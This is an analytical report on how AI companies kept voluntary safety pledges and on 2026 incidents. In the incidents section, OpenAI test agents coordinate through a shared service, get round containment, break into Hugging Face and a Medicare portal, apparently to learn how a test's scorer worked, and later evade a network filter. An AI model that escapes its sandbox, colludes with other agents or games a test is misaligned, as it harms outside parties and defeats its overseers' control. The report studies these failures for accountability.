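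None of these figures measures what the pledge changed. A company that had red-teamed its models for years before 2023 got the same point as one that started because of the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment within, for example, six months, partly so that outsiders can distinguish existing practices from those the pledge prompted.

### Objections to the scores

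Companies can object that they never promised to publish most of this. Only the commitment on public reports required publication, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company might also have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret, or no right to release information it shared with a government. Still, each of the three indicators on model weights was met by at least one company, so some disclosure seems possible without helping thieves.

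Some companies also described their compliance more favourably than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers had already counted that material as public reporting, and gave points for sharing only when a company passed on something more. Salesforce cited its payments to people who find security flaws, but got no point because it had not stated that the programme covered its AI systems.

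Meta made a better objection to another assessor, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported his complaint that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested its models for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor to self-copying. That may be a sensible test, but the pledge explicitly names self-copying. An accident investigator might have accepted the hacking test as an alternative and closed the matter.

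Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. But in 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before knowing whether the model was safe. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had rushed the internal tests through in a week. The score doesn't reflect this because the researchers excluded news reports.

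Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically keeping most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are among the most important flaws in an AI model. Compared with Wang and colleagues, he was more generous in judging whether companies had complied but more critical of the value of their compliance.

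### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to assess their models' risks, including before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments.

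*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. At least two of the other eight, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), still had none on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Between 12 and 18 signatories had therefore published one by that date.

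Twelve out of twenty is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. It is also a count of adoption by named firms. Most trade associations in other industries never produced such a count for the advice they sent to members.

All three Chinese signatories were among the eight. Even without a framework, Chinese companies have to register public-facing models and pass security assessments before release. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, those rules mostly concern content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes, the subject of the Seoul promise.

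A published framework may also require very little. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of experts review the frameworks. The panel found that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. xAI had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

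### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and committed in it to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment, and Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems. Under the new version, Anthropic would only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause.

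Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may be little safer, and the less careful companies take the lead. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when it is hard to keep. If four companies each wait for the others to pause, none of them will.

By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Institute notes that every such statement was conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first. AI companies have rarely come so close to openly saying that they will wait for one another before taking a safety measure.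 Pausing is an extreme case, though, because it is hugely expensive and its benefit, unlike that of monitoring test systems, depends on what rivals do.

The Seoul promise to stop had no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could argue that a risk is tolerable if rivals would create the same risk anyway. If companies may read the promise that way, it hardly restrains them. The count of published frameworks doesn't measure this, because Anthropic had a framework both before and after February 2026.

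METR's policy director worried that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises so gradually that no single step provokes a reaction. A scorecard that records only whether a framework exists would not show this increase either.

### Recommendations to each company by name

The Summer 2026 edition of the Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the areas they knew, and the Institute averaged their grades. The report then makes recommendations to each company, which makes the index the closest equivalent in AI to an investigator writing to each company separately.

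| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the 2026 survey | One of its recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes | Reverse the retreat on pausing |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes | Remove leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes | Establish an executive risk officer and an independent audit |
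| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes | Set up audits of the safety framework |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes | Publish a full safety framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No | Publish a full safety framework |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No | Build a substantial safety team |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No | Publish a full safety framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No | Publish a full safety framework |

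The changes in grade are weak evidence of changes in conduct, because the Institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, and the panel differed slightly. Small differences in score can also change a grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and one passage of the report gives it a C+. xAI would have passed with another 0.05 points.

Knowing what became of each recommendation would be more informative. The eight reviewers of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Winter AI Safety Index* (2025), also wrote recommendations for improvement, but the Institute doesn't give them closure statuses as the CSB would, so readers have to piece together the outcomes from what the Summer report describes.

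The companies' record of following the index's recommendations is mixed at best. In earlier editions, reviewers criticised the lack of measurable thresholds, and in Summer 2026 they still had to tell Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. On pausing, the same four companies had moved in the opposite direction from what the reviewers wanted. Meta had published a more detailed framework, however, and Google DeepMind had extended its own to cover manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company. These are real improvements, but the index may have had nothing to do with either, since legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching and Meta had also changed its leadership.

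Naming a company was evidently not enough to make it act. But this is a poor test of whether naming helps, because the Institute gave every company in the index its own recommendations. There was no comparison group of similar companies that received only general advice.

The recommendations also differ from an accident investigator's. They don't follow an accident, they have no deadline, and some are too vague to check, such as treating prevention "as seriously as interpretability/detection". Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations, word for word.

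On 20 April 2026 the Institute e-mailed the companies a survey of 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Only five of the nine answered, even though the index gives credit for answering. xAI, which had answered for every earlier edition, did not. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also reported five participants for the previous edition, when the index covered eight companies.

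A company that answers frankly may also attract criticism that less open rivals avoid. Of the nine companies, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it admitted that the testing ended only "after some period of broad internal use". The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess those risks before such use. It did not recommend this to the other eight companies, though some of them may do the same as OpenAI.

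Companies could fairly object to parts of the scoring. One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees loses credit for its opinion, whatever precautions it takes. The Institute also acknowledges that it must assume companies' reports are truthful, and that it can't assess what they spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it.

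The next edition could settle some of this by listing all 30 recommendations and what each company did about them. The responses to the advice on thresholds would be especially useful, since four companies received that advice in similar words.

### Forum members and other companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum do better than other companies on every scorecard. They averaged 74.4 per cent on the White House commitments, against 40.7 per cent for the other signatories, and every member scored higher than every non-member. All six members have published a safety framework, compared with six of the other 14 companies that signed in Seoul. The four members in the Institute's index average 2.07, while the other five companies average 0.64. All four members answered its survey, but only one of the other five did.

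A small part of the gap exists because Forum membership itself earns points. In the White House study, members got credit for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely because they were in the Forum. Without those two indicators, members average 72.6 per cent and non-members 42.1 per cent.

The more serious problem is that these companies already differed from the others before they joined. The Forum requires a record of safety work for entry, so its members would be expected to score higher. They also have the money for safety teams and for staff to write the documents that researchers score. Adobe and Salesforce mostly sell other software and had less reason to hire either.

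Company size can't fully explain the scores, since Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, scored 13.3 per cent. However, Apple signed the commitments a year later than most and had only recently released its AI product. Prior interest in safety may matter more than size. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had no comparable entry test, and its members polluted more than similar firms that hadn't joined.

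The scores also cannot separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effect of signing the pledge early, because the July 2023 group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7 per cent, below the average of the September group, which might mean that signing early has little effect. But Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, so Inflection's score is weak evidence for this.

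Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, almost a year after the four founders. At the end of that year they scored 66.7 per cent each, while the founders averaged 78.3 per cent. The gap could mean that membership gradually improves a company, or that the keenest companies founded the Forum. Meta still received an F in the Institute's December 2024 index, seven months after joining, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. Researchers could learn more by scoring Amazon's and Meta's documents from before and after May 2024 and comparing them with those of a similar company that stayed out, such as Nvidia.

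### The European code and American state laws

Governments have begun to build a durable alternative to the companies' voluntary system, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the Institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before that alternative was in place.

Signing the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", whether or not they sign. Companies that sign can use the code to demonstrate that they meet those duties, and those that don't must demonstrate it in another way. The Forum's expectations, by contrast, apply only to companies that join it.

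The code is also more specific than the Seoul commitments. Before signatories put such a model on the market, they must have a safety framework that ties risk levels to measurable abilities. At least one level must describe abilities that no current model has, so that the company plans ahead. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

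By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing has not reliably predicted what companies then published. Meta produced a more detailed framework even though it hadn't signed. Mistral signed but had published no framework by June 2026, though it may have shown regulators something privately. Two cases are too few to conclude that signatures don't matter, but Meta's framework is consistent with the company responding to the law.

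California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The duty to follow it is new because it is legally binding, so the state can fine a company for a violation, which it could not do when a company broke its Seoul promise. The largest fine is $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size. New York's similar law takes effect a year later and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

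Neither state writes the framework for the company, so a developer that must follow whatever it publishes has a reason to promise less. A lawyer might well advise it to delete a pledge to pause while regulators still can't enforce that pledge. Anthropic removed its pledge in the second month of the California law. It gave a different reason, and the timing may be a coincidence. Still, the Institute describes fuller frameworks with weaker commitments, which is what one would expect if companies were preparing for enforcement. A law that set the thresholds would remove that incentive, but legislators would have to decide how much risk is too much. Companies have so far mostly avoided putting that into numbers.

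## AI incidents of 2026: who was told to change, and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model set up to carry out a long task with little supervision. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that another of its agents had broken into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, three months earlier. Both incidents led to published lessons or recommendations, but the AI industry has no standing board to check whether they are carried out, and most of the evidence on what OpenAI changed comes from OpenAI.

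### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet, but all of them could download software through one shared internal service. Agents used that service first as a message board and later as a route to the internet. From 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

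OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes signs of trouble weeks earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again.

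Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Staff had noticed the message board in May and again in June, so "missed" is only partly right, but during the July repair the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about it or realise why it mattered. This looks like Thompson's problem of many hands inside a single company, where some people had the information and others decided whether testing was safe. OpenAI has not published what the staff were thinking, and they may simply have underestimated the danger. Testing continued even though the warnings were about as direct as an investigator's letter could be.

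| Incident | Discovery | Disclosure | Corrective action reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents reach the internet through the shared service | Around the same time, by an internal team | To the public in August | None at the time |
| 26 June to 4 July: agents take control of the service | Alert on 27 June, control discovered on 5 July | To the software's maker on 6 July, to the public in August | Service rebuilt with restrictions, 5 and 6 July |
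| 8 to 13 July: agents get out again and break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | To the public on 21 July | Test blocked and internet access cut from 20 July, research models shut down by 23 July, training of the main model stopped on 25 July |
| 19 June: an agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | By 12 August | To the Australian agency on 10 September, to the public later that month | New internal measures, described in October |

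OpenAI's July repair did not have the effect the company wanted. It blocked the routes that agents had already used, but they found another. If an investigator had recommended closing those routes, OpenAI could truthfully have reported on 7 July that it had done so.

### Lessons for OpenAI and for everyone else

OpenAI's plan has four parts, all for OpenAI to carry out: containment, monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as their developers intend) and incident response. The August report also contains advice for other organisations, and METR had made a recommendation to AI companies in July.

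| Lesson or recommendation | Addressee | Action reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stop test systems from reaching the internet indirectly | OpenAI | Removed the shared service from the test environment and began restricting connections elsewhere |
| Monitor the reasoning that models write out during training and tests | OpenAI | Expanded monitoring, with the goal of covering all work in which models use tools |
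| Train models not to break out or cheat, and test whether they do | OpenAI | Began extending existing training methods and tests |
| Decide who can stop a test, and when they must | OpenAI | Began adding a protocol to its incident response plan |
| Repair the flaws in the shared software | JFrog, its maker | Worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs |
| Prepare for attacks by groups of AI agents, with several independent defences | Organisations in general | Nobody has to report any |
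| Log incidents and let independent researchers investigate serious ones | AI companies in general | OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group |

OpenAI made no recommendation to governments, and its advice to other organisations is far less specific than its plan for itself. It sensibly advises them to assume that attackers will work faster and combine weaknesses, but no firm has to respond, and nobody could tell when the work was done. The repair of the shared software is more like a recommendation to a manufacturer. JFrog knew exactly which flaws to fix, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it.

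OpenAI lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but several were unfinished, including tools it was still "developing" to test its defences automatically and to halt tests across the company. The CSB would probably class much of the plan as "Open – Acceptable Response", its grade for a satisfactory promise. Removing the shared service went further because it changed the test environment, although OpenAI's statement is the only evidence outsiders have of the removal.

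A rule for responding to alarms is the easiest measure to check, because an auditor could trigger an alarm without warning and time the response. Staff called to a serious alert are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule addresses the failure of 27 June, when people investigated an alarm correctly but then let the test continue.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI knew what to look for when it made the comparison. Its older tools had also given useful alerts, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

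An easier remedy is to leave safeguards on during tests. In a new version of the test, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. But companies deliberately remove some safeguards to measure a model's full abilities. Leaving them all on would make the tests safer but less informative, so the people who need the results would resist a recommendation to do so.

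OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks in August. The changes didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. It did not wait for its competitors to stop too, unlike the companies that had endorsed a pause only if everyone took part. But OpenAI's pauses were narrower than the one those companies had endorsed, and it had an immediate reason to pause because of how its own models had behaved.

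### What the outside investigators could check

After the breach, METR called on AI companies to record incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR wanted. On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed terms for an investigation, so readers can compare the recommendation with what one company allowed.

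| What METR wanted investigators to be able to do | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Read complete records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for the origins of the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
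| Judge whether the planned fixes would address the causes | Outside the agreed scope |

This partly carries out the recommendation, which is much better than nothing. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then brought them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for six days in total. It let them read the agents' reasoning, which companies rarely show to outsiders. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing for the analysis.

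But the investigators were not supposed to assess OpenAI's fixes, its safeguards or its own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its main findings and identify improvements, but it was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so it was hardly an independent judge of whether OpenAI had done enough.

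METR and OpenAI also differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI describes them as cheating by searching for solutions online. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hiding the answers better would remove much of the incentive if the agents mainly wanted the answers, but not if METR is right that they had already worked out how to produce them and thought the scorer would reject them.

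Both accounts point to another possible remedy, in which ExploitGym's creators would remove or repair its faulty tasks. That work would benefit every company using the test, which is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot case. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's plan does not recommend that the creators fix the tasks, though blocking the test removed the immediate problem at OpenAI.

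### Whether the lessons reached other developers

Other developers had reason to check their systems before July. In May, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases escaping from test environments or hiding what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR information for the report. METR also notes that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards, so OpenAI's lesson about shared services probably applies to those companies too.

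Between late July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents involving their own models. OpenAI's disclosure may have led them to search old records, in which case they learned from another company's incident. Each company might equally have found its incident through ordinary monitoring, or have disclosed it because journalists were asking. The order of the announcements isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would help if each company stated what prompted its search, when the search began and how many past tests it covered.

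Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July prompted OpenAI to contact it the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI was not checking for misbehaving agents. It found stolen credentials matching those in Hugging Face's investigation only on 20 July, after a separate alarm, and disclosed the connection a day later (OpenAI, 2026). A company that reads about an accident elsewhere may naturally check whether it was harmed before considering that it might be the cause.

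Outside testers could pass lessons between developers more directly than an association does. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, by Dubach, reports that OpenAI described incidents involving Britain's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, as separate from the Hugging Face breach. If a tester uses the same faulty environment for several developers, one repair protects them all, and a letter to the tester reaches the people who must make that repair. The developers would still have to fix their own environments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can also share warnings under its information-sharing agreement, but the Forum does not publish which members act on them.

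On the evidence so far, OpenAI, the company that had the accident, made the most visible changes. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but so could the fact that OpenAI was under pressure to publish its corrective actions and its competitors were not. A competitor might have closed the same gap in July without telling anyone.

### Three months before Australia knew

The Medicare case is a clearer example of a lesson spreading, although within a single company, OpenAI. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched records of past tests and training for similar behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that billions of runs were under review. OpenAI found that on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching public spending on medicines had broken into a portal for Medicare statistics. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*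 reported that OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaviour by agents a week earlier.

The agent got around blocks on the portal and accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and his deputy called the intrusion unacceptable, but the deputy described its impact as relatively minor.

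OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI e-mailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed its delay in reporting the breach to "validating and investigating the facts".

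The breach therefore went undocumented for up to 54 days, and OpenAI took at least another 29 to report it. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach could have shortened only the second period. With a three-day deadline starting on 12 August, the agency would have had the e-mail by 15 August, still eight weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI would need better monitoring to shorten the first period, and the Australian government was responsible for the nine days that passed after the e-mail.

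White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded its initial responses "fell short". The apology and the new measures followed public criticism, as did Didion Milling's response to the CSB.

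### Eighteen recommendations, mostly for officials

The Australian government set up a Rapid Review of the incident. The prime minister's department ran it with several agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The review mainly covered how the government itself handles cyber incidents involving AI. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

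The main recommendations reported in the press are addressed to the government or its departments. OpenAI's conduct prompted them, but OpenAI doesn't have to carry them out:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore legal protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.
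- The Attorney-General's and Home Affairs departments are to work with the federal police on options for criminal penalties. One option is an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system.
- The government is to engage with the companies that build the most advanced models.

Recommendations to "consider" or "explore" something are easy to satisfy. A department that studied compulsory reporting for a year and then rejected it would have carried out Recommendation 3. Some press accounts made the commitments sound firmer. In one passage, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* said the recommendations included creating a criminal offence, although the departments are only to examine options. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) more accurately reported that the published review created no new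 duty and set no start date.

The government's full acceptance isn't surprising, because its own agencies conducted the review. Services Australia, whose staff had taken a day and a half to notice OpenAI's e-mail, helped examine the government's response. That gave the review people who knew what had happened, but made it less independent than an investigation by the CSB or the NTSB. Without the findings, outsiders can't check whether the recommendations deal with the causes of the delay.

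The minister responsible for the Medicare web portal asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better protected website, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Anyone could check whether this was done by looking for the data.

### The standards Australia proposed

On the day it accepted the recommendations, the government also announced that it would make safety and security protections compulsory for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

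1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. allow independent evaluation of the models;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Each duty matches a recommendation that a parliamentary committee made in a letter to the prime minister on 12 October. The government adopted those recommendations as policy within a month, whereas the FAA took eight years to issue its rule on cockpit voice recorders. Unlike the FAA's rule, the Australian policy was not yet binding. The government planned to introduce legislation in 2027, but had not yet drafted it,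 defined a frontier AI company or set a reporting deadline for companies.

If Parliament passes such a law, it will apply even to developers that have never had an incident in Australia. OpenAI's published lessons and METR's call don't bind those companies. The law could therefore overcome free riding if the regulator can detect companies that don't comply. An agent's intrusion is hard to detect from outside when even the developer takes nearly two months to notice it, so the duty to allow independent evaluation may matter as much as the duty to report.

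OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Each company currently decides whether to disclose an intrusion. Disclosure can attract criticism, so companies that disclose more have a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone. They may also find it easier to support a duty in principle than a short deadline with a large fine.

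### Proposals for an AI investigation board

METR's proposal would cover part of what an accident investigation board does. Independent researchers would find out what happened and why, with access to models, records and staff. But each company would still decide whether to invite them, and the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, does not include anyone to track the recommendations until they are carried out.

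Critics of the terms OpenAI set for METR argue that a neutral investigator should have access like the NTSB's and control over its own report, and that the law should compel companies to cooperate after incidents above a certain severity. Such an investigator could have examined the May and June warnings and the July repair, which fell largely or wholly outside METR's work. It could also have asked OpenAI in December for proof that its August plan was complete.

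Such a board might discourage openness. METR acknowledges that, during its investigation, it worried its work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders after a serious incident. This concern affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. A board with legal powers would not need an invitation, but it would still depend on companies to detect and report incidents. Australia's Recommendation 4 is one answer to this problem. The parliamentary committee had similarly recommended limits on using a company's voluntary disclosures against it in enforcement. If the protection is too broad, though, a company could escape a penalty for serious negligence by reporting it promptly.

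Companies can also object that investigators would see trade secrets and information useful to attackers. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from its agents' reasoning and required paraphrases elsewhere. A board could keep such material confidential and still publish its recommendations and their status, since an attacker would learn very little from a statement such as "all test systems now run without internet access". A company's promised completion date is harder to justify keeping confidential.

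A public board would also struggle with the amount of evidence. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They reported that it made errors and that they probably hadn't caught them all. A public board would need a lot of computing power and, ideally, a model from a different developer.

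A board would also need rules for preserving evidence. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and locked away the research model. This was a reasonable way to contain it, but it meant that METR could not run the model to see how it behaved in similar situations. An investigator with legal custody of a copy, kept on an isolated system, could test the model while keeping it contained. The investigator would have to be very sure of the isolation, because this model has already got out of one isolated system.
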